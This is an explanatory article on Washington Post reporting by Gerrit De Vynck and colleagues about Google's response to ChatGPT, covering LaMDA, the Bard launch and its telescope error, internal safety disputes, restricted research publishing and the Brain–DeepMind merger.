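# Gerrit De Vynck's reporting on Google's AI race after ChatGPT, from Bard to Gemini

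## What Google had built before ChatGPT, and the code red that followed

Gerrit De Vynck is a technology reporter who covered Google for The Washington Post as the company tried to respond to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Google had invented much of the technology behind ChatGPT and had its own conversational system, which it had mostly kept from the public. Over the next eighteen months, Google released a rival chatbot called Bard, merged its two main AI laboratories, renamed the chatbot Gemini and began placing AI-written answers in its search results. De Vynck's articles, many of which he wrote with colleagues, often Nitasha Tiku, describe these changes through the people who made or opposed them. Employees and executives disagreed about whether Google had been too slow and whether it then became too hasty.

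De Vynck covered Google for Bloomberg News before he moved to the Post. He joined Bloomberg in June 2013 and covered Canadian telecom and technology companies, then IBM, before joining Mark Bergen in covering Google and its parent company, Alphabet, according to Roush's *Bloomberg's De Vynck moves to Google beat; Carville to cover IBM*. Much of his Google coverage concerned the company's staff. Fortune's *Gerrit De Vynck* page includes 2019 stories about employees' demands that Google avoid work for US border agencies, and about its firing of four people whose supporters called the dismissals retaliation for protest. Prowly's *Gerrit De Vynck* page gives his title at the Post as AI and algorithms reporter. For a similar beat centred on Alphabet, the Post sought candidates with sources inside Google, according to an undated advertisement carried by Talking Biz News. Whether he still works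 at the Post is less certain. HumanX's *Gerrit De Vynck*, a biography on the site of a conference due in March 2027, describes him as a Post technology reporter in San Francisco, but the wording dates back to 2025. In February 2026 the Post announced cuts that would drastically shrink its San Francisco bureau, Columbia Journalism Review reported.

### The technology Google already had

ChatGPT is built on a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next words, which lets it answer questions and write prose. During training, the model assigns a probability to every fragment of text that might come next, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the fragment that actually did. To write an answer, the trained model picks a likely fragment, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Nothing in this process checks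 whether a sentence is true, so a fluent false sentence can be as probable as a true one. Most of the worries Google stated in 2022 stem from this problem.

Google itself developed the transformer, the design that made such models practical. Eight researchers described it in the 2017 paper *Attention Is All You Need*. Earlier language systems mostly processed a sentence one word at a time and kept a running summary, which tended to lose information from much earlier words. A transformer compares each word directly with the others in the passage, calculates how much weight to give each, and combines their information in those proportions. The comparisons can run in parallel, so developers could train much larger models on much more text.

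Google had other advantages. It bought the AI laboratory DeepMind in 2014 and gave away its machine learning software, TensorFlow, in 2015. By 2016 its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, was promising an "AI first" company. The Post's reporters recounted this history in January 2023 in *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT*, which survives in The Philadelphia Inquirer's copy. Google also used its advances in language understanding in search, where users benefited without talking to a model.

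LaMDA, short for Language Model for Dialogue Applications, was the Google system that most resembled ChatGPT. Google first showed it in May 2021 and kept it largely in-house. In August 2022, the company opened a limited version to consumers through an app called AI Test Kitchen. By then LaMDA was already famous because Blake Lemoine, a Google software engineer, had told the Post that he had come to believe it was sentient. Lemoine, who later left the company, also told the paper that Google had planned a full public release by the end of 2022. If he is right, ChatGPT came out before a launch Google had already planned. But the claim comes from one former employee, and no such launch took place.

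The novelist Robin Sloan tested an AI writing assistant from Google's researchers before ChatGPT came out. In an Associated Press report that Fortune (2023) carried, Sloan said he was impressed at first but then let down "in a thousand little ways", because the program had no real idea what was going on. One novelist's trial of one tool proves little about LaMDA, but it is some evidence that the technology Google was holding back was not a finished product.

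Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, told the Post's reporters that OpenAI's underlying technology was not necessarily better than Google's or Meta's. The difference, he said, was that OpenAI had spent two years using a crowd of people to rate answers as good or bad, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers usually collect these ratings, train a second model to predict them, and then adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher predicted ratings. Initial training teaches the language model to continue text plausibly, and the feedback then steers it towards answers that people want.

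On this view, caution hurt Google more the longer it lasted, because a company that didn't release its model learned less about what users liked. Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer paper's eight authors, had left Google to found the chatbot company Character.AI. He told the Post that engagement there rose by more than 30 percent the first time the company applied user feedback. Paid testers can supply some of the same information without a public launch, so Google could still use the method, but with feedback from fewer people.

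### Why a chatbot alarmed a search company

Google makes most of its money from advertising, chiefly from ads on its search page. A user types a query, Google returns a list of links, and advertisers bid for places among them, paying mostly when someone clicks. A chatbot that replies with a single answer leaves fewer places to sell and gives the user less reason to click.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and *How ChatGPT rewired the tech world* (Axios, 2023) dates a profound shift among the largest technology companies from that day. ChatGPT had more than a million users within five days. Less than a week after the release, Fortune published *OpenAI's ChatGPT could start a search engine revolution. Should Google be worried?* (Carpenter, 2022). At a Google all-hands meeting in early December, one of the most popular questions from employees was whether the company had missed an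 opportunity, given how long it had had LaMDA.

CNBC broke the story of that meeting, and Slashdot's *Google Execs Warn Company's Reputation Could Suffer If It Moves Too Fast* quotes its report at length. Jeff Dean, the long-time head of Google's AI division, answered that Google faced far more "reputational risk" than a start-up and was therefore moving "more conservatively than a small startup". He cited problems with factual accuracy in search-like uses and with bias, toxicity and safety in others. He thought the technology was not yet ready for a broad rollout and that the models then open to the public had faults of their own. Gizmodo, also working from CNBC's report, noted that a faulty chatbot could damage people's trust in Google's other products.

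But Dean also told employees that Google was "absolutely looking to get these things out into real products", where until then it had used them "under the covers". Pichai said the company had a lot planned for 2023 and needed to be "bold and responsible". In the same month, James Manyika, Google's senior vice president of technology and society, spoke at a Fortune conference of an "extraordinary range of risks and challenges". Curry (2022), in *Google SVP Cautions Against Launching AI Products Too Quickly*, interpreted this remark as a case for going slowly.

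The New York Times made the code red public in December 2022, when Grant and Metz reported that ChatGPT's release had led "Google's management" to declare one. This internal alarm made a response to ChatGPT a priority. One executive described the effort as make or break for Google's future, according to the passage of the Times report in Slashdot's *ChatGPT Is a 'Code Red' for Google's Search Business* (2022). In January the Times reported that Google intended to unveil more than 20 products during 2023 and demonstrate a version of search with chatbot features, and that Pichai had brought the founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, back into discussions. It cited a slide presentation and two people with knowledge of the plans. The Times also reported a proposed "green lane", a shorter route through the company's process for assessing and reducing potential harms. The Post's reporters credited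 the Times when they mentioned the code red and the green lane a week later.

Briefly's *Google is now the best at AI*, a digest of a Computerworld column, says Pichai "supposedly" declared a code red, "something he later denied", but it gives no date for the denial and doesn't quote him. That is thin evidence, and the denial may not even contradict the original report, since Grant and Metz attributed the declaration to management. The January report attributed it to Pichai by name. A chief executive can truthfully deny having issued a code red while managers under him are using the phrase and acting on it. So the denial, if he made it in that form, is evidence about who raised the alarm, but hardly about whether there was one. The slide presentation is better evidence than the phrase "code red" because it recorded plans.

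Dean and Pichai had told staff a few weeks earlier that products were coming and that the risks were serious, so the alarm does not show that they had misled them. The green lane is harder to reconcile with that meeting, where Dean argued that Google had more to lose from errors than a start-up did. ChatGPT's success had made waiting riskier for Google, but it had not made Google's models any more accurate.

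### The Post's article of 27 January 2023

Three reporters, Tiku, De Vynck and Will Oremus, wrote *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT*. Some copies don't credit all three, such as the one on Yahoo, which names only Tiku (2023). De Vynck's share is easily missed or, in discussions of his work, overstated.

The three reporters interviewed six current and former employees of Google and Meta, some of them anonymously, and concluded that ChatGPT was creating pressure inside both companies to move faster, "potentially sweeping safety concerns aside". Six is a small number for two companies of that size, and the reporters did not say how many came from Google. The article is strongest where named people describe what they did or saw, and weaker as a guide to what Google's workforce thought.

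Google's executives had two recent examples from Meta, one of a dull launch and one of an embarrassing one. Three months before ChatGPT came out, Meta had released a chatbot called Blenderbot, which its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, called boring "because it was made safe". It changed the subject if a user brought up religion, for example, though it had still made racist comments. In November Meta released Galactica, a tool for summarising scientific research, and withdrew it after three days of criticism.

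The reporters gave several reasons for Google's slowness. The clearest was that chatbots often got facts wrong and changed their answers when a user rephrased the question. A search page lists a range of sources for the reader to choose from, while a chatbot gives one answer that sounds authoritative. A former Google AI researcher said that many people inside the company were nervous about the change and that Google did not want the responsibility. Google had been slow and careful even with Instant Answers, an earlier feature that put short replies above the links.

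Even an accurate answer can get a company sued. If Google's chatbot gave a single answer that turned out to be harmful or plagiarised, the company might be more legally exposed than if it had linked to someone else's page. American law largely protects search engines from liability for what other people publish, but at the time it was unclear whether that protection would cover text written by a company's own model.

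The article mentions lost advertising space only in passing, which is surprising given how much of Google's income depended on ads. The reporters assume that a single answer would displace valuable ad space, then move on to liability. Google had an obvious incentive to protect ad sales, but no employee in the article describes a product held back for that reason, and the article gives no evidence that the incentive determined any decision.

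These three reasons apply most strongly to changing search. They are much weaker explanations for why Google did not offer LaMDA as a separate chatbot with warnings attached, as OpenAI had done with ChatGPT. Fear of bad publicity explains that better. The reporters wrote that some of the anger and frustration with Google's safety process came from a sense that the company never turned its most advanced work into products because a model might show bias and make headlines. There were precedents for such publicity. Microsoft had pulled its chatbot Tay within a day in 2016, after users prompted it into racist and antisemitic posts. In 2018, Google faced a consumer backlash over Duplex, a system that telephoned restaurants without disclosing that it was a machine, and a staff protest over Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for analysing drone imagery. It published its AI principles after those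 two disputes. A Google employee who worked in AI said people saw OpenAI as having "fewer sins to pay for".

Employees had been sending memos for years about adding chat functions to search, which they saw as an obvious next step, but they told the reporters they also understood why Google hesitated. Former employees were blunter. David Ha, a research scientist who had recently left Google Brain, an AI research group inside the company, warned on Twitter that if Google didn't ship products, it would be remembered for training a generation of researchers who "went on to deploy the technology at other companies". Former Google researchers had founded several start-ups in the previous year or so, including Character.AI, Cohere and Adept, which gave his warning some support, although founders of rival companies have their own reasons for calling a former employer slow.

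Timnit Gebru agreed that Google had been slow but rejected the engineers' explanation. She had helped lead Google's Ethical AI team until 2020. According to the Post, the company fired her that year over a paper criticising large language models; Google maintained that it had accepted her resignation. Gebru told the reporters that people who warned of harms had never had the power to delay anything: "If we were lucky, we'd get invited to a meeting." In her view, Google had held back its tools because it lacked a strong enough business reason to risk its reputation. She suggested that executives might take that risk if they now saw a threat to their core business.

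Both explanations hold that Google was protecting its reputation, as Dean had explicitly told the all-hands meeting, but they differ over whether the review process itself slowed releases. The green lane is evidence for both sides. The proposal to shorten review suggests that the engineers were probably right about the delays. Yet it came only when a competitor appeared, while the models' known faults were unchanged, as one would expect from Gebru's argument. Gebru is a critic with a personal history at the company, and she was no longer there to see the decisions of late 2022. Even so, her account explains the timing better. It is weaker on the technical doubts, which Dean had raised and Sloan's experience partly supports, and Google could have had both a poor product and little incentive to launch it.

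Google spokesperson Lily Lin told the Post that AI was "foundational and transformative technology", but that Google had to consider its broader effects on society and was still testing its systems internally to make sure they were helpful and safe. In her statement, Lin did not mention the green lane or claim that reviews would take as long as before. Rumman Chowdhury, who had led Twitter's machine-learning ethics team until Elon Musk disbanded it, expected companies like Google to increasingly sideline their internal critics as they tried to catch up with OpenAI. Google announced Bard ten days after the article appeared.

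## Bard: the February announcement, the demo error and the March release

Google announced Bard on Monday 6 February 2023, less than 24 hours before Microsoft showed reporters a version of its Bing search engine that used OpenAI's technology. Microsoft's plans were hardly secret, since it had invited a journalist from a trade site the previous Thursday, according to Danny Goodwin's *Alternative facts?* in Search Engine Land.

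### Three days in February

In *An important next step on our AI journey*, Pichai (2023) said "trusted testers" would try Bard first and the public would get it within weeks. Bard ran on a small version of LaMDA, which needed much less computing power, so Google could serve more people and collect more feedback. Pichai promised to combine that feedback with internal testing until the answers met a "high bar for quality, safety and groundedness in real-world information". He also announced AI-written answers in search for questions with "no one right answer", such as whether the piano or the guitar is easier to learn.

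De Vynck covered the announcement for the Post under the headline "Google fires back at rivals with plans for chatbots in search". A South African newspaper's copy, The Washington Post's *Google answers ChatGPT with its own chatbot* (2023), omits his name. He presented Bard as Google's reply to accusations that it was slow, and noted that AI safety and ethics experts were worried that the largest companies were now speeding up. He explained that Google had used language models for years to interpret queries, so that someone who typed "TV show about a witch with a talking cat" would find *Sabrina the Teenage Witch*. Bard would write the answer itself, using what it had learned from other people's text, and De Vynck expected this to intensify publishers' old complaint that Google was taking their content.

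Microsoft held its event in Redmond on 7 February. Google livestreamed its own from Paris on 8 February at 2.30 p.m. local time. Prabhakar Raghavan, one of Google's most senior executives, told the audience that with generative AI "the only limit to search will be your imagination". Google showed Bard listing the pros and cons of electric cars and planning a trip through Northern California. It also showed new features for Maps and its image search tool, Lens. One presenter could not find the phone for a demonstration.

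### What Bard got wrong

Bard's best-known error appeared in an advertisement, although many accounts place it in a live demonstration. On 6 February, Google posted a short animation on Twitter in which a user asks Bard which discoveries by the James Webb Space Telescope would interest a nine-year-old. Bard gives three answers, the last of which wrongly credits the telescope with "the very first pictures" of any planet beyond the solar system.

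The Very Large Telescope in Chile took the first such picture in 2004, about seventeen years before Webb's launch. It shows a planet about five times as massive as Jupiter orbiting a brown dwarf, and astronomers confirmed that the object was a planet after another year of observations, according to NASA's *2M1207 b* (2010).

Astronomers were the first to notice the error. Android Authority reproduces a correction that the astrophysicist Grant Tremblay posted on 7 February, and Digital Trends reproduces one that another user posted the same day. The error became news on 8 February, hours before the Paris event, when Reuters published *Google AI chatbot Bard offers inaccurate information in company ad* (Coulter, 2023), which reported that the advertisement already had more than 880,000 views. The Verge's *Google’s AI chatbot Bard makes factual error in first demo* (2023) credits New Scientist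 as well.

Bard's claim closely resembles a true one. In September, NASA announced that astronomers had used Webb to take a direct image of a planet outside the solar system "for the first time" (NASA, 2022). This was a first only for Webb, and NASA noted further down the same post that Hubble had taken such images before. A language model learns which words tend to occur together, and "Webb", "first", "image" and "exoplanet" occurred together in a lot of news coverage that autumn, so Bard could have repeated them without the context that limits "first" to Webb. The post is the most likely origin of the error, though nobody outside Google has traced it there.

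Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a more general explanation in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. A model that wrote only true statements could also tell true statements from false ones, so a model that can't tell them apart, because the false ones look just like the true ones, will sometimes write false ones. Later training tends to preserve these errors, since most tests give a mark for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a one-in-five chance of being right therefore earns a fifth of a mark on average, which is more than admitting ignorance earns. The explanation of how the errors arise fits the Webb error well. Whether the point about scoring also applies depends on how Google graded Bard, which it has not disclosed.

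Pichai had written that Bard drew on information from the web, but looking up the answer there may not reliably have prevented the error. PetaPixel's *Google’s Bard AI Chatbot Shares False Photo ‘Fact’ in its Debut* (2023) reports that Google's ordinary search returned the same wrong answer when asked who took the first photo of an exoplanet. Tremblay, however, told New Scientist that ordinary Google had the right answer and that the company "didn't fact check on their own website", as quoted in The Shortcut's *Google’s new Bard AI fluffs its first demo with factual blunder*. PetaPixel and Tremblay typed slightly different questions, so both accounts may be right.

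Google spokesperson Jane Park told The Verge that the error showed the importance of rigorous testing, "something that we're kicking off this week with our Trusted Tester program". By that account, Google advertised Bard's answers before outsiders had begun to test them. This was a poor defence, because someone could have caught the error without a test programme by checking three sentences.

### How far the shares fell, and why

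Published figures for the fall in Alphabet's shares on 8 February differ mainly because reporters took them at different times of day. Bloomberg's *Alphabet falls most in three months on Bard accuracy concerns* (2023) reported the shares down 9 percent at 11.26 a.m. in New York. The shares then recovered slightly and closed at $99.37, down 7.68 percent, according to MarketBeat. So "as much as 9 percent" is the low point during trading, and "about 7 percent" or "nearly 8 percent" is roughly the day's result. In *Google’s AI new chatbot made a $100B mistake in a demo ad*, Olson (2023) wrongly reported for NPR that the shares had balanced out by the close. The mistake probably comes from a line in Reuters' *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad* (2023) about after-hours trading, when the price was roughly flat.

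The $100 billion figure fits the closing price. Alphabet was worth $1.35 trillion the week before (Bove, 2023, *A robot’s $100 billion error*). A 7.68 percent fall from that is about $104 billion, while a 9 percent fall would have been more than $120 billion. The shares fell again on Thursday, to $95.01. Bloomberg's *Alphabet’s $100 Billion Stock Swoon Shows AI Stakes Are Rising* (2023) put the two-day loss at about $170 billion while Thursday's trading was still under way.

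Headlines such as Bove's and Olson's attributed the fall in Alphabet's shares to the error alone. The timing doesn't show whether the error or the Paris event was responsible, because investors could react to both when the stock market opened. The Reuters story was already out, and the event had begun an hour earlier, at 8.30 a.m. in New York. CNBC's report, which survives as Newsio's *Alphabet shares fall 7% following Google’s A.I. event* (2023), ties the fall to the event and never mentions the telescope. Reuters attributed it to both the inaccurate answer and an event that "failed to dazzle", with no details of how or when Bard would become part of the main search engine.

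There are better reasons to doubt that one sentence about a telescope cost Alphabet $100 billion. Tremblay's correction was public on 7 February, and Alphabet's shares still closed that day at about $108. Microsoft's shares rose 4.2 percent that day on the Bing news, which suggests investors were already betting on who would win in search. Alphabet had lost only 2.8 percent the week before, when its earnings missed analysts' estimates. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told Reuters that Google had "fallen asleep" on putting the technology into search and that its scramble to catch up had led to a rushed announcement and the wrong answer. On that reading, the error mattered to investors mostly because it confirmed a fear they already had. The fear didn't last long. By 10 May the shares were back where they had stood when Microsoft announced the new Bing, according to an Associated Press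 report in Fortune.

Google's staff were at least as critical as the analysts. On internal message boards they called the announcement "rushed", "botched" and "un-Googley", and several blamed Pichai by name, as CNBC reported and gHacks' *Google employees criticize Bard's botched announcement* summarises.

### The release on 21 March

Six weeks later, Google opened Bard to people in the United States and Britain who signed up for it. That day, De Vynck and Tiku reported in the Post article *Google’s catch-up game on AI continues with Bard launch* that some employees were frustrated and said the company had "dropped the ball" on generative AI. Some blamed the slow start on Google's worry that releasing the technology too early could hurt its reputation. Dean had given staff the same explanation in December, but these employees offered it as a complaint. The article cites anonymous sources without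 saying how many, so it shows that some employees were frustrated but not how widespread the frustration was.

Employees were also confused about what Bard was for. In Paris, Raghavan had used it to answer the kind of question people often type into Google, with search results on the screen. An executive then told employees at a town hall that Bard was not meant as a search tool. At the March release, Sissie Hsiao, one of the vice presidents in charge of Bard, called it "a creative collaborator" that was "complementary to search". Lemoine told the reporters that the uncertainty went back to autumn 2021, when Google had still not decided which product would get LaMDA first, with search and the voice assistant as the main candidates.

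Google caused some of this confusion by presenting two products at once, a chatbot on a separate website and AI-written answers inside search. But the change of description also lowered the standard Bard had to meet, because people more readily forgive factual errors from a brainstorming partner than from a search engine. Pichai's post had promised "fresh, high-quality responses" and used a factual topic, the discoveries of a space telescope, as its example. The button under each answer let users put their question to Google Search instead, which suited the more modest description.

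De Vynck and Tiku described two restrictions on Bard. Google capped the number of exchanges in a conversation to keep users from goading Bard into the combative personality that Microsoft's chatbot had developed over sessions lasting hours. The cap works because a chatbot bases each reply on the conversation so far. A long exchange that has turned hostile will most likely stay hostile, and starting a new conversation removes the hostile text. Google had also switched off Bard's ability to write computer code, which the reporters called a key limitation compared with ChatGPT.

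In its press demonstration of Bard, Google deliberately showed reporters an answer about easy houseplants in which Bard had invented a scientific name. Hsiao and Collins (2023) used the same example in Google's own announcement, *Try Bard and share your feedback*. Bard had called the ZZ plant *Zamioculcas zamioculcas*, when its name is *Zamioculcas zamiifolia*. They added that Bard does not always choose the most probable next word, because that would make its answers dull. Showing reporters a mistake was sensible after the February demo error, because a company that points out an error in advance cannot be embarrassed by it in the same way. However, this does not help users spot other errors.

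Bard kept making errors after its release. Liedtke (2023) reported in *Google’s AI-powered Bard is put to the test* that the Associated Press tested Bard for several hours in its first week and got some very good answers and some mistakes. Prakash (2023) reported in *Google U.K. boss says you can’t trust its chatbot Bard* that the head of Google's British business was still telling people in July not to rely on it for accurate information.

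### The warnings inside Google

De Vynck and Tiku's sources mostly thought Google had been too slow. Other reporters found employees who thought it was now moving too fast, including the people whose job was to review its products.

The New York Times was first to report the internal objections to Bard, in an early April article reproduced by Communications Today as *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*. In March, two reviewers working under Jen Gennai, the director of Google's Responsible Innovation group, submitted a risk evaluation of Bard. They believed that the chatbot made inaccurate and dangerous statements, and they recommended blocking its release. Two people familiar with the process told the Times that Gennai removed the recommendation and played down the risks. Gennai replied that reviewers were not supposed to say whether an experiment should proceed, and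 that she had "corrected inaccurate assumptions, and actually added more risks and harms".

About two weeks later, Bloomberg published an investigation that drew on 18 current and former workers and internal documents. Insurance Journal republished it as *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023). Google had asked employees to try Bard shortly before the release, and one called it "a pathological liar". Another wrote that its advice on landing a plane regularly led to a crash, and a third wrote that its scuba diving answers would probably cause serious injury or death. In February, an employee had posted a note to an internal group saying "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch", which nearly 7,000 people viewed.

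Bloomberg also reported that Google had lowered its standard for releasing products, which it scores in several categories before launch. At a meeting in December 2022, Gennai told her group that child safety still had to reach 100 percent. On "fairness", Google's term for reducing bias, she said "we might be at 80, 85 percent, or something", where the aim had been 99. Employees said leaders expected the public to forgive faults in anything Google called an experiment. They also said managers had told safety and ethics staff not to get in the way of the new tools.

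Bloomberg's sources said Gennai had overruled the evaluation. She responded that the decision was not hers alone. By her account, she added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed the analysis to senior leaders, who judged a "limited experimental launch" appropriate, with more training, guardrails and disclaimers. Google said that responsible AI remained a top priority and that it had kept the release limited because of these debates.

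In her replies, Gennai did not deny that she had changed the document or that the reviewers opposed the launch. She disputed that they were entitled to an opinion on the launch and that her changes made the risks look smaller. Nobody outside Google can judge the effect of her changes without seeing both versions. The dispute over the reviewers' role matters more, because if she did remove their recommendation, senior leaders may have approved Bard without knowing that the people who had examined it wanted to stop it. No article establishes what those leaders saw.

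Some Google employees told Bloomberg that the safety checks had been sufficient and that Bard was safer than its competitors. This defense has some merit, because Google did restrict Bard with a sign-up list, capped conversations and no coding feature, which put it at some disadvantage to ChatGPT. But these limits did little to prevent false statements, the reviewers' main objection. Google relied largely on warning labels to address that problem.

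### Whether rivals changed the plan

De Vynck and Tiku judged that Google's response had been "incoherent at times and appeared to be rushed". They cited the missing phone, the error in the announcement, and the contrast with Microsoft, which had let journalists use its chatbot at its own event and soon opened it to the public. Eli Collins, the vice president who ran Bard with Hsiao, told them that the recent excitement would not influence Google's plans: "We're pretty much marching down that path that we were on". Elizabeth Reid, a vice president for search, denied at the government's antitrust trial later in 2023 that Google had hurried Bard out because of Microsoft's event. She said that Microsoft's announcement had contained errors too, and that Google had been hesitant to put the technology forward because of its mistakes.

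Reid is right that an error does not prove haste, since careful companies' chatbots also make errors. Goodwin, who called her testimony an attempt to rewrite history, pointed out instead that Google had announced a product almost nobody could use, the day before its rival's event. That is good evidence that Google rushed the announcement, but weaker evidence that it rushed the work behind it, since LaMDA was years old.

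The evidence about the work comes from inside the company, and most of it contradicts Collins. Soon after ChatGPT's release, Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, told the executives who review the company's advanced technology that Pichai was pushing hard for a release and that they should fast-track AI projects. The Times heard this in a recording of Gennai describing the meeting to her staff. An employee working on AI told Fortune in February that Google had accelerated its timelines and was "trying to respond super quickly". In *Google’s ‘Wartime’ Urgency to Chase ChatGPT Shakes Up Culture*, Victor reported that managers on the project talked of "Bard speed". A legal review could start and finish in a day, and a feature that once took a quarter took a week. The pace startled some staff and invigorated others.

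Two years later, Hsiao and more than 50 other current and former employees spoke to Wired. According to Quartz's summary, Google had given the team 100 days to build a rival to ChatGPT. Bard opened 111 days after ChatGPT did. Hsiao said the company had wanted "quality over speed, but fast", and compared the work to "sprinting a marathon". Collins could still say that Google had always meant to release something like Bard, but a 100-day deadline is hard to reconcile with his claim that the plan had not changed. Hsiao called the telescope error "an innocent mistake", but a team with more time would have been more likely to catch it.

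## Closed research, merged laboratories and AI in Search, February to May 2023

In February 2023, as Google was preparing Bard for the public, Jeff Dean told the company's researchers that they could publish a paper only after Google had turned the work into a product. Tiku and De Vynck revealed the order on 4 May in the Post article *Google shared AI knowledge with the world — until ChatGPT caught up*. They interviewed 11 current and former employees for the article.

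### The end of open publishing

Google's researchers had published nearly 500 papers since 2019. Open publishing helped the company recruit, because scientists build their reputations on papers. In *Career Update* (2025), Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who joined Google Brain in 2018, called it "by far, the best place to go to perform research in an open environment". Feber's *Google to increase secrecy with AI advancements* describes Dean's rule as a reversal of the earlier practice, in which researchers published first and a product might follow.

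Dean's reason was that OpenAI had kept up with Google by reading its papers. The obvious example is the transformer, the T in ChatGPT. But the papers explain only part of OpenAI's success, because OpenAI also refined its model with human ratings and let the public use it. Google had a working chatbot and could have done both without keeping its research secret. A publishing rule also doesn't stop researchers from leaving with what they know, as Shazeer had when he founded Character.AI.

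OpenAI was becoming more secretive too. *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up*, a Fox Business article summarising the Post's findings, also quotes OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever, who told The Verge that the company had been "wrong" to share its research so widely because AI as intelligent as people would be too powerful to give away. Sutskever was worried about danger and Dean about competition, and these concerns lead to different rules. A company worried about danger would withhold its most powerful techniques and keep publishing work on safeguards. Dean's rule let researchers publish even a powerful technique once it was in a product, but made them hold back even a harmless one until then.

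Some of the employees who spoke to Tiku and De Vynck welcomed the change. Others feared that another laboratory might publish the same result first and get the credit while Google was still building its product. They also feared that Google would use the rule to suppress critical papers. That fear was reasonable, because a study of bias in a language model never becomes a product, and a rule that puts products first leaves it unclear when the researchers could publish it. Gebru left Google in 2020 after a dispute over a paper of this kind.

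Later reporting partly bears out both fears. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind, formed by merging Brain and DeepMind, had introduced tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some sensitive papers about generative AI (Nolan, 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*). The newspaper's sources were seven current and former DeepMind scientists (The Next Web, 2025, *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*). Three former researchers said the unit was most reluctant to share innovations that competitors could exploit (Slashdot, *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research*).

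Researchers also told the Financial Times that DeepMind had held back work in which Google's own models performed worse. But Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that DeepMind had also held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, so protecting Google's image was not the only motive. DeepMind responded that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies so that its teams could still contribute to research elsewhere.

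The restrictions may have led some staff to leave Google. Zeki Data, a British company that tracks researchers' careers, calculated that Google DeepMind was hiring about 12 researchers and engineers for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two by the third quarter of 2026. Its founder, Tom Hurd, told Fortune that the decline coincided with the tighter publishing rules. Nolan reports that rivals were also offering enormous pay and shares in companies about to go public, so the figures don't show how much of the decline was due to the rules.

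### Two laboratories under one chief

Google announced the merger of Brain and DeepMind on 20 April 2023. Tiku and De Vynck described Brain as a group shaped by its researchers' own interests and DeepMind as one with a single focus set from the top. DeepMind had built AlphaGo, which beat the best human players of the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Alba and Love (2023) reported in *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* that people inside Google typically saw DeepMind as working on ideas that might have no direct use in the company's products. The transformer had come from Dean's side of the company.

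Google therefore put DeepMind, the group less associated with its products, in charge of the research behind them. It probably chose DeepMind because the group could direct many people at one goal, which suits building a single very large model better than letting researchers choose their own projects. Neither Pichai nor Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, gave this reason in public.

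Hassabis gained the most authority, as chief executive of the combined unit. In a note to staff that Google published, Pichai called Dean's new post of chief scientist an "elevated role" that reported directly to him. Two people familiar with the matter told Alba and Love that Dean was moving out of management and would no longer oversee large teams. Both descriptions can be true, since a more senior title can come with fewer people to manage. Pichai also asked Dean to help lead the development of a new series of models that could handle several kinds of data, such as text and images, which Google later named Gemini.

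James Manyika took over the rest of Google Research, including its work on privacy, health and responsible AI. Five weeks later, he and Dean signed the post *Google Research at I/O 2023* under their new titles (Manyika and Dean, 2023). Eli Collins, who had run Bard with Hsiao, joined Hassabis's leadership team at Google's main AI laboratory as vice president of product.

Pichai and Hassabis each promised more speed and more safety. Pichai wrote that the merger would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI" and help Google build more capable systems "more safely and responsibly". Hassabis argued, in the message that Google DeepMind (2023) published, that building general AI safely meant solving some of the hardest scientific and engineering problems of the time. To do that, he wrote, the unit needed to work "with greater speed" and simplify how it made decisions.

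Hassabis's argument works better for research than for releases. A laboratory that solves technical problems sooner may find safeguards sooner. But deciding whether to release a product often means waiting for someone to look for faults, and a simpler process could leave fewer people able to object. Neither man named a test that a model would have to pass or a person who could stop a launch. The only new body Hassabis announced was a scientific board to oversee the progress and direction of research. The day before, Bloomberg had reported that employees complained Google was compromising on misinformation and other harms to catch up with ChatGPT.

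DeepMind's leaders took charge of the merged unit, but Google's commercial needs increasingly determined its work. A former DeepMind engineer told Fortune in 2026 that people who joined before 2023 had expected a research laboratory, "and suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". Carlini, who had come from Brain, called the merger the most important change when he explained why he was leaving. Nolan (2026) reports in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* that Hassabis gave up the chief executive's title in August 2026 to become chairman, and that Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over daily operations under Pichai. Dean left the company the same day.

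### Bard's test scores and Google's search revenue

Tiku and De Vynck also reported that Google had adopted new measures for evaluating AI products, which helped it launch them faster. For Bard, the company set roughly 20 policy priorities. Some employees found this system robust, but others said Google collected the test scores for show.

These judgements may describe different parts of the same process. A long list of priorities can make a test thorough, but the test's effect depends on what happens after a bad score. Bloomberg reported that Google had lowered its standard on fairness and that reviewers had wanted to block Bard but failed. An employee who designed the tests could reasonably call them robust, and one who watched the launch go ahead could reasonably call them performative. The charge that they were performative is more serious, because even an excellent test doesn't protect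 anyone if managers can lower the pass mark when a product misses it.

Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis and later left Google, told the reporters that Google had protected its revenue by holding back its technology. His claim goes further than Gebru's, which was that Google lacked a strong enough business reason to release its chatbot. This account also suited Suleyman, because he was now a competitor. Fortune (2023) had written the day before about Pi, the new chatbot from his start-up, Inflection AI.

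Suleyman later gave a more mixed account on a podcast, which ITPro's *‘LaMDA was ChatGPT before ChatGPT’* reports. He said about half the people at Google were "brutal skeptics" of LaMDA who argued that it would never be safe, would always invent facts and would undermine the search business. The other half thought it was the future of search. "We were desperate to try and ship it," he said. In this version, the sceptics were worried about safety and accuracy as well as revenue. It is the more believable version, partly because it is less flattering to his side, since the sceptics were right that the technology would keep inventing facts.

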